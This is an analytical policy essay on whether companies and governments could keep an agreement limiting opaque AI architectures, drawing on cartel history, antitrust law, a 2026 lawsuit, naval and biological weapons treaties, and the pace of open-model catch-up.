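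Punishment deters cheating only if it comes while the cheater still has something to lose. Suppose two companies play Gan's game every quarter instead of once. A company that cheats earns 3.2 a quarter until its rival responds, and 1.0 a quarter in the open race that follows. If both keep the pact, each earns 2.5 a quarter. Let δ be the value a company puts on a payoff next quarter relative to the same payoff now, and k the number of quarters its rival takes to respond. The company does better to keep the pact if

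δᵏ ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

A company that values future payoffs 10% less for each year of delay would keep the pact even if its rival took ten years to respond to a breach. If the company instead thinks each quarter has a 50% chance of being the last that matters, because somebody may win the race for good, its rival would have to respond within about five months. Slow punishment could work for the makers of light bulbs, who expected to sell bulbs for decades, but not for AI companies that expect the race to end soon.

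The obvious way to punish a company that breaks the pact is to use the forbidden design too. In Gan's example the threat is credible, because once a rival has defected, a company does better by racing than by holding back. But training a new model may take months unless the company already has a design in reserve, which a limit on search would forbid it to develop. Abandoning the pact also increases the danger to everyone, including the punishing company. Phoebus's fines were better because they punished a member without ending the agreement. AI companies could copy them, for instance by depositing money in advance to cover fines.

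New competitors hurt Phoebus, which faced cheap Japanese bulbs and, from 1931, a Scandinavian cooperative that undercut its prices. Outsiders also ended the delay in California. New companies are slow to enter frontier AI because experiments need so much computing power. But the pact could make entry easier, since a newcomer that had not signed could use a more efficient design that the signatories had given up.

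AI companies may have a reason to keep a pact that Stigler's theory doesn't include. They may sincerely fear the designs they have agreed to avoid, whereas members of a price cartel charge the agreed price only because it pays. If the companies do have this fear, their situation may be closer to a stag hunt, and they mainly need reassurance that the others will keep to the pact. They could also make the pact public and invite inspectors, while the carmakers had to hide their understandings from regulators. It is a separate question whether the law would let them do this.

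### What American and European law forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements among competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they won't consider any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se.

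An architecture limit is narrower than a pause, because the companies that agreed to it could still build and sell as many permitted models as they liked. A court might therefore treat it as a product standard, which would normally fall under the rule of reason. Even so, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would do better to argue that their limit helps competition, for example because customers buy more AI when they can trust it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's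 lawyers also have to consider the risk of triple damages, and of years of litigation even if the company wins.

The risk depends heavily on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. The scheme has several versions:

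| Version | What each company commits to | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| Formal agreement | Pausing under terms agreed with its rivals | High, possibly illegal per se |

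The pacts most likely to hold are also the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Commitments, verification and penalties help make a pact effective, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove it exists. The Phoebus cartel's testing laboratory and fines, for example, would have been strong evidence of an agreement.

American antitrust law has some exceptions, but none fits a design pact well. Companies may jointly ask the government for regulation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and for some standard-setting bodies, but its protection for research ventures excludes most agreements that restrict what members may research on their own. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers and state governments can still sue. The Defense Production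 Act offers a stronger defense for voluntary agreements, but only if the government sponsors and approves them. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

European law is more explicit about research. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements that "limit or control" technical development. The diesel case was the first in which the European Commission punished a cartel for restricting technical development alone, with no price-fixing. The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardize the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop dosing software. By analogy, AI companies could probably agree on how to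 measure opaque serial depth, but they would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed on a maximum.

Article 101 allows an exemption for an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no restriction it doesn't need, and leave substantial competition in place. A limit on unreadable designs might pass, since the companies could still compete over everything else. The third condition looks hardest to meet, because a critic could propose a milder measure, such as testing every model before release.

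If a pact is illegal, a company that kept it could not sue a rival for breaking it. Article 101 makes a prohibited agreement automatically void, and American courts also refuse to enforce one when doing so would carry out the illegal restraint. Both the United States and the European Union also offer immunity from public penalties to the first member that reports a cartel, as Daimler's case shows. A company could secretly break an AI pact, report the pact to the authorities when other members became suspicious, and leave those that had kept it to pay the fines.

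### The lawsuit of September 2026

The companies have already faced this problem in court. In the September essay that proposed limits on the rate of AI progress, Amodei wrote that the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin providing assurance about safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

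Less than a week after the essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies largely on public statements by the companies' leaders. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July, and that OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed on September 15 that three of the companies had been working together for several weeks.

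In a lawsuit described in Levine (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for steady improvement, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that this has not yet shown up in any product.

Proving an agreement may be just as difficult. Altman's clearest commitment was to copy Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes these evaluators as having offices, badges and company laptops. Letting them in doesn't slow the companies' work. The private meetings may be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. If companies signed a limit on architecture research, future plaintiffs could use the document to prove that they had agreed.

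By early October all four companies had received the complaint, but none had responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for December 23. No court has certified the subscribers as a class.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself, and the companies' right to ask for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. This matches the legal line in Felstead's account, but it is awkward for an architecture limit, because a company that gives up a better design alone may lose customers to its rivals.

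A company could try to stay within the law by announcing that it will avoid a design for as long as its competitors do. Anthropic has similarly said that it would expect to join a pause if other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. If each company made such an announcement and watched the others, the result would work much like a pact. A court might treat it as one, especially if the companies had discussed the announcements beforehand.

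### Whether the companies could get an exemption

An antitrust exemption has poor political prospects. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, Huamani reports. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. However, senators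 tried to add an AI exemption to a defense bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The suspicion is reasonable because Phoebus also presented itself as a technical standards body, and an architecture limit could easily favor the companies that wrote it. If the limit allowed their own models but banned a newcomer's cheaper design, they would profit even if that design was safe.

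In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought an ordinary standard-setting organization might be enough.

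The experts disagreed about whether existing law can protect genuine safety work. Several thought that the rule of reason could. One said that the authorities have neither the expertise nor, arguably, the power to weigh safety against competition, and cited the *Professional Engineers* case. This expert preferred guidance to an exemption because the authorities can withdraw guidance once new technology makes it outdated. The Chamber didn't name the experts or say how many answered, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists hold each view.

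Antitrust guidance may come fairly soon, because the Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). It would help most with modest forms of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from useful cooperation such as joint safety testing. But guidelines don't bind courts, so companies that agreed to give up a profitable design would still be taking a risk.

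### A private pact compared with a government limit

A law that forbade certain architectures would avoid most of these problems. As Felstead notes, a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. The law would also bind domestic companies that had refused to sign a pact, and a court could punish violators. An employee who reported a violation would help enforce the limit, whereas the same report under an illegal private pact could destroy the pact.

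The main advantage of a private pact is speed. A few companies could agree on a technical rule within weeks and change it when automated research found a new kind of design, while legislators might need years. The companies also know their own systems best, so a government would depend on them for advice. One workable division of labor would have the companies develop the measurements, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the government set the limit. The European Commission allowed the German carmakers a similar arrangement, in which they could share standards and software but had to compete on how well they cleaned the exhaust.

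The wording of the law would affect what companies choose to invent. California's rule took effect only once pollution controls existed, which gave carmakers a reason not to develop them. If an architecture limit forbade a design only until safety tools could handle it, companies that wanted to use the design would instead have a reason to fund those tools. They would also have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools worked, so someone else would have to test them.

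A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to use the banned design. This matters to the Trump administration, which wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

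## Would rival states keep to a treaty on AI design?

A treaty between the United States and China would close that gap, but neither country could take the other to court for breaking it. Each government would have to judge whether the other was complying and decide what to do if it wasn't. Governments have limited weapons this way before, with mixed results. Two cases are especially relevant because one covered ships visible in a harbor and the other covered work that fits inside a laboratory.

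### Limits on warships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped an expensive race to build battleships. It limited individual ships as well as whole fleets:

| Type of ship | Largest ship | Largest guns | Total for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons | 16 inches | 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
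| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, with exceptions up to 33,000 | 8 inches | 135,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons | 8 inches | No limit until 1930 |

The signatories also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this pause to the end of 1936 and added fleet limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, although France and Italy did not accept the fleet limits.

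No signatory secretly built an extra battleship. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the battleship limits the most successful arms control of the period. They attribute this success to spies being able to check compliance without inspections.

Spies were worse at estimating how much ships weighed. Italy declared its battleship Littorio at 35,000 tons, but it displaced more than 40,000. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were also well over their limit. Britain discovered this in 1936, when one of them needed repairs in the British dockyard at Gibraltar, but chose not to protest.

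Other designs complied with the treaties as written. After the 1930 treaty limited how many cruisers with 8-inch guns Japan could have, Japan built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which put the ships in a different category. It designed them so that 8-inch guns could be fitted later, and made the change once the treaties had lapsed. An AI developer could do the same much faster with a looped transformer if the number of loops is just a setting. It could train a model that complies with a limit on depth, then increase the number of loops after the agreement ends.

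Designing around a limit can also make a product less safe. The 1930 treaty didn't count ships under 600 tons, so Japan crowded heavy weapons onto small torpedo boats. One of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934, and about 100 of its crew died.

Japan left the agreement openly. Many of its naval officers had always resented being limited to three-fifths of the American tonnage. In 1934 Japan asked for equality, Britain and the United States refused, and Japan gave the required two years' notice. Its naval staff had already requested designs for a much bigger battleship, and the treaty did not forbid design work. In 1937 Japan began to build the Yamato behind screens, at nearly twice the old tonnage limit and with 18.1-inch guns that it described as 16-inch. American intelligence did not establish the ship's true size until about the end of the war.

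In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit battleship guns to 14 inches, with a clause that let them return to 16 inches if Japan refused to join. The United States used the clause, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them on its next five battleships.

The limits on battleships held for about 14 years, with some cheating over weight, and ended because Japan no longer accepted a lower limit than its rivals. China could come to see a limit on AI architecture research in the same way if it appeared to preserve an American lead. Japan could also legally design the battleship Yamato while the limits still barred it from building the ship. A rule that restricted scaling up new AI architectures but not searching for them would allow the same kind of preparation.

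### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention does not list forbidden germs, so it covers new discoveries automatically, much as Article VIII of the draft AI treaty would. But whether a laboratory is breaking the rule depends largely on its purpose, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

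The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian medical industry, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years over whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the program was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

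A program of that size stayed largely hidden for 14 years after the convention came into force, so a forbidden architecture project could be very hard to find. It would need far fewer people, and an accident would not expose it by leaving a cluster of victims downwind.

Without inspections, false suspicions also persisted. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, believed that the United States was cheating too until he visited American sites in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American weapons program in 1969. The United States could stop regardless of what the Soviet Union did because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects the best AI to decide the balance of power has no comparable deterrent to rely on, so a violation of an architecture limit would be more likely to end the agreement.

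Members later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably not catch violators and would endanger national security and American companies' trade secrets.

### What inspectors learn

That American objection is an example of a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. States often refuse because the rival would see too much. Inspections under a treaty must be likely to uncover cheating without giving the inspecting side a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

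In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is its expected gain from cheating.

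Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But an inspector may also find a base's weak points or recruit a source, which gives the inspecting state an advantage in a conflict. That state may then break the deal itself to use this advantage.

In the model, everyone knows immediately when an attempt to arm succeeds, but a new AI architecture can work for months without a rival noticing. If success stays hidden, the expression in brackets shrinks to τ. With λ at 10% and τ at 20%, for example, the chance that a cheating state loses its reward in a given period falls from 28% to 20%.

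Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, a broad arms treaty would have required inspections. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

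The conflict between inspection and secrecy is probably sharper for AI architectures than for battleships. Measuring a battleship shows an inspector whether it complies, but not how to build a better one. To check an AI model's architecture, an inspector has to see, directly or indirectly, how the model works, which may be what its developer wants to protect. Inspections would also expose legal methods, because an inspector can't tell that a model is permitted without examining it.

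AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and have physical access to hardware and research projects. This access would make an unapproved training run much harder to hide, but it would also let any inspectors from a rival state see the laboratory's other work.

Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how much exposure a government might accept. Suppose the stronger country expects 75% of strategic control, with or without a treaty, and saves no money by complying. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% under the treaty and 40% in an open race. It would then prefer the treaty if inspections left it with at least 42% of the control. If it thought a race carried only a 20% risk, it would need to keep at least 64%. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore tolerate much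 more intrusive inspections than one that doesn't.

Two changes could reduce the exposure of design secrets. Inspectors could report only a design's opaque serial depth, though a rival would have to trust whoever calculated it and know that the measured design was the one in use. Publishing research, as in Plan A, would leave inspectors few secrets to steal, but the leader would already have disclosed them to its rivals.

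Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than others. For each of 24 military technologies, they examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Widespread use makes inspections more dangerous because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

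| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections but need them less |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states need intensive inspections and can often accept them | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Architecture research seems to belong there because permitted and forbidden designs run on the same chips in the same buildings, and the companies that run them also serve much of the economy. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not which architecture runs inside it. The naval treaties are therefore a more encouraging precedent for limits on computing power than for limits on design.

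### What the two governments have done since September

Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly proposed a limit on AI architecture. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that when Xi visited the White House on September 24, President Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should always remain under human control. The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

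On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would help a future architecture limit because the parties would need common tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from sharing such work, since China may well make the next breakthrough in safety testing. China already requires developers to register and test models, so it has officials who could apply a ban at home.

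Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

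In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. It restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. An architecture limit would require both governments to give up some of that competition.

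Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls may help the United States stay ahead, but they also make an efficient architecture more valuable to China, which would need it to make up for the chips it cannot get. China would therefore have a stronger reason to break a treaty that forbade the most efficient designs.

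The relationship between the United States and China is fragile. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and that the consultant George Chen thinks the two sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Could a pact survive without trust?

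Connor Martin, a national security specialist interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks commercial pressure strongly discourages a slowdown. AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for one in September. Investment in AI may reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a decision that hurts the companies could affect the whole economy. Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build whatever is possible. These points are mainly about companies, but a government that depends on AI investment for growth would face much of the same pressure. A limit on a few designs would probably create less of it than a general slowdown, at least until one of the restricted designs proved much better.

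A pact might still work between governments that distrust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, unusual growth in computing power, and development practices that make it much harder for humans to see what an AI system is doing. The last sign would cover many of the designs that an architecture limit is meant to forbid.

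Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. The body can't fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. That pressure works on most countries, but it would work less well on the two largest economies, which other countries can't easily avoid. Some warning signs are also harder to detect than others. A government can estimate a rival's computing power from outside, but it needs access to the rival's models to learn how readable they are, which brings back the conflict between transparency and security.

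The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different doubt about whether China would sign. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A confident government might not feel threatened by an eight-month gap, and so might see no reason to accept a very invasive treaty. One of Plan A's creators conceded that this would weaken the case that China would want a deal, but added that the United States would want a deal more if China were catching up. In general, the country that is falling behind has more reason to sign, but the treaty can't come into force unless the leader signs too.

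### Who decides which designs to ban

Even two governments willing to keep the treaty would need a way to settle disputes over new designs, such as the Chinese architecture in Plan A that learns on the job. If bargaining over it fails, each government's one drastic option is to destroy the other country's AI chips, which the plan makes possible. A country that did this would expect to lose its own chips in return.

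The essay's critic suspects that there is no milder procedure because one that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. Greater bargaining power also does not improve a government's judgment about safety.

Plan A's co-creator still considers case-by-case bargaining better than no agreement. The critic answered that leaders would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for a definite threat to their economies. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the evidence that an AI design is dangerous would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance if its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's.

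The critic is right that this would make the treaty harder to sign, though a fixed procedure wouldn't guarantee that the treaty lasted. The naval treaties settled most questions in advance with numerical limits, and Japan left because it rejected those limits. The Biological Weapons Convention relied on a general principle and sent complaints to a body where the accused state could block any action.

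With only two parties and no deciding vote, the rule for designs still in dispute matters a great deal. If new designs stay legal until the parties agree, the rule rewards haste. Under a whitelist, either government can block a safe design simply because the other country's company invented it. An agreed measurement such as opaque serial depth could settle many cases automatically, but it wouldn't settle Plan A's example of a model that keeps learning, because a model can do that without reasoning any longer out of sight.

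A temporary freeze might be easier to accept. Either government could suspend work on a new kind of design for, say, three months while both sides tested it, and the suspension would end unless both agreed to extend it. The company that made the discovery would lose some of its head start, and under Plan A its rivals could use that time to prepare to use the same design.

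## What would open-source developers and states outside the agreement do?

Even if the United States and China both kept a treaty, everyone else would still be free to use the forbidden designs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under an architecture limit, unlike under a pause, members would keep improving their permitted models, but an outsider might have a better design that the members had promised not to use.

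### Who the outsiders are

States that never signed could do the most with a forbidden design. They can pay for large data centres, keep inspectors out and welcome foreign companies. A company from a member state might therefore move its research to one of these states, or secretly fund a laboratory in one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, also worries about individual researchers emigrating. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them could help a foreign program a great deal.

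Open-weight developers publish the parameters, or weights, of their finished models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Academics and hobbyists mostly publish ideas and code. They rarely have enough chips to train a large model, but a company or a state can use what they publish.

Nobody has the authority to sign an agreement on behalf of all the open-weight developers, academics and hobbyists who are often called the open-source community. A government couldn't easily pay them to comply either, because offering money to everyone working on forbidden designs would attract more people to the work. Fining the first developer of such a design also wouldn't delete the copies that others have made.

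Governments can still bind the organizations that open-source developers depend on. Funders and universities can attach conditions to grants and computing time. Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, could remove a forbidden model, but people who had already downloaded it could share it.

The large laboratories matter most, because few others can train a competitive model. One such laboratory is Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. It listed on the Hong Kong stock market in January and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center. A company like that has shareholders, offices and a government that can give it orders. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so a treaty that China signed and enforced would cover the open-weight developers who could do the most with a new design. Those it couldn't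 reach would mostly have few chips.

### How useful is a new design to a small group?

A small group with modest computing power can discover an architecture, but it may not gain much from using it. The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues project a ratio of about 352 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale they use for 2023.

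Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better ways of encoding word order, seemed to help about equally at every scale. Together, these improved training efficiency less than tenfold. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at larger scales. At small scale, all the known improvements add up to less than a hundredfold gain.

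Developers with a lot of compute have probably gained the most from new algorithms. Some new designs might even do worse than existing ones at small scale, so a small group could overlook them.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolations. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large scale because they were building ever larger models. An outsider with few chips would look for designs that work well at small scale, and automated research makes that search cheaper. Such an outsider may therefore find more than past results suggest.

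The draft treaty's ceiling for unmonitored training is 10²² operations, close to the scale at which the 352-fold advantage is projected. Sixteen chips, the number the treaty exempts from monitoring, could complete a run of that size in about a week at full theoretical speed. An outsider could therefore get much of the benefit of another advance like the transformer without a large data centre.

If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations, an outsider with a ten-thousandth of that compute would still start far behind, and even the transformer's projected advantage would make up only a small part of the difference. A forbidden design would help a hobbyist build a better small model, while a state with tens of thousands of chips might use the same design to compete with the leaders. The greater risk from small groups is probably that they publish a design that a larger developer or state then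 uses.

### How quickly outsiders catch up

The computation needed to match any existing model falls over time. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach each level. This amount fell 60-fold per year on a weighted average across the levels, and 16-fold at the median. After considering other evidence, the author settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

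Most other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a several-fold yearly fall likely and tenfold or more possible, but says that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The estimates also measure different things. The usual threefold figure covers only the first stage of training, while the 60-fold figure also includes later training and what new models gain by learning from older ones.

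These differences matter a great deal for how long a shortage of chips would hold outsiders back:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 10²² operations can match a model that took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years |

The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more computation per question, which a figure for training leaves out. The results for separate levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. But when the author removed the two models the critic blamed for the high result, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic also agreed that threefold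 was too low.

Outsiders catch up partly by training on the output of leading models and reading what the leaders publish. They would get much less of this help with a design that no member used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that developers with little compute catch up in the long run as long as the field shares at least some progress, but may take much longer if companies keep their innovations to themselves.

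Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

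The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests when it was released in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well behind the newest models in cybersecurity.

These lags suggest that outsiders could match a design within a year of a member using it. They are little evidence about a forbidden design, which an outsider could be the first to use.

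### How outsiders weaken the members' resolve

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies outside the agreement to undercut those inside, because they wouldn't have to pay for compliance. Companies that lost business would then lobby their governments against the agreement. Companies in undecided countries would lobby to stay out, since they could make huge profits from a breakthrough without paying for the harm it might do to everyone else. Small countries might also hesitate to join because members would have to share the cost of monitoring outsiders.

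Customers are already moving to cheaper models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An AI investor predicted that open-source models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. Parties to an architecture limit would lose additional customers only if the forbidden design made outsiders' models even better or cheaper. If it did, customers who choose a model for its price would be unlikely to pay extra so that someone else could read its reasoning.

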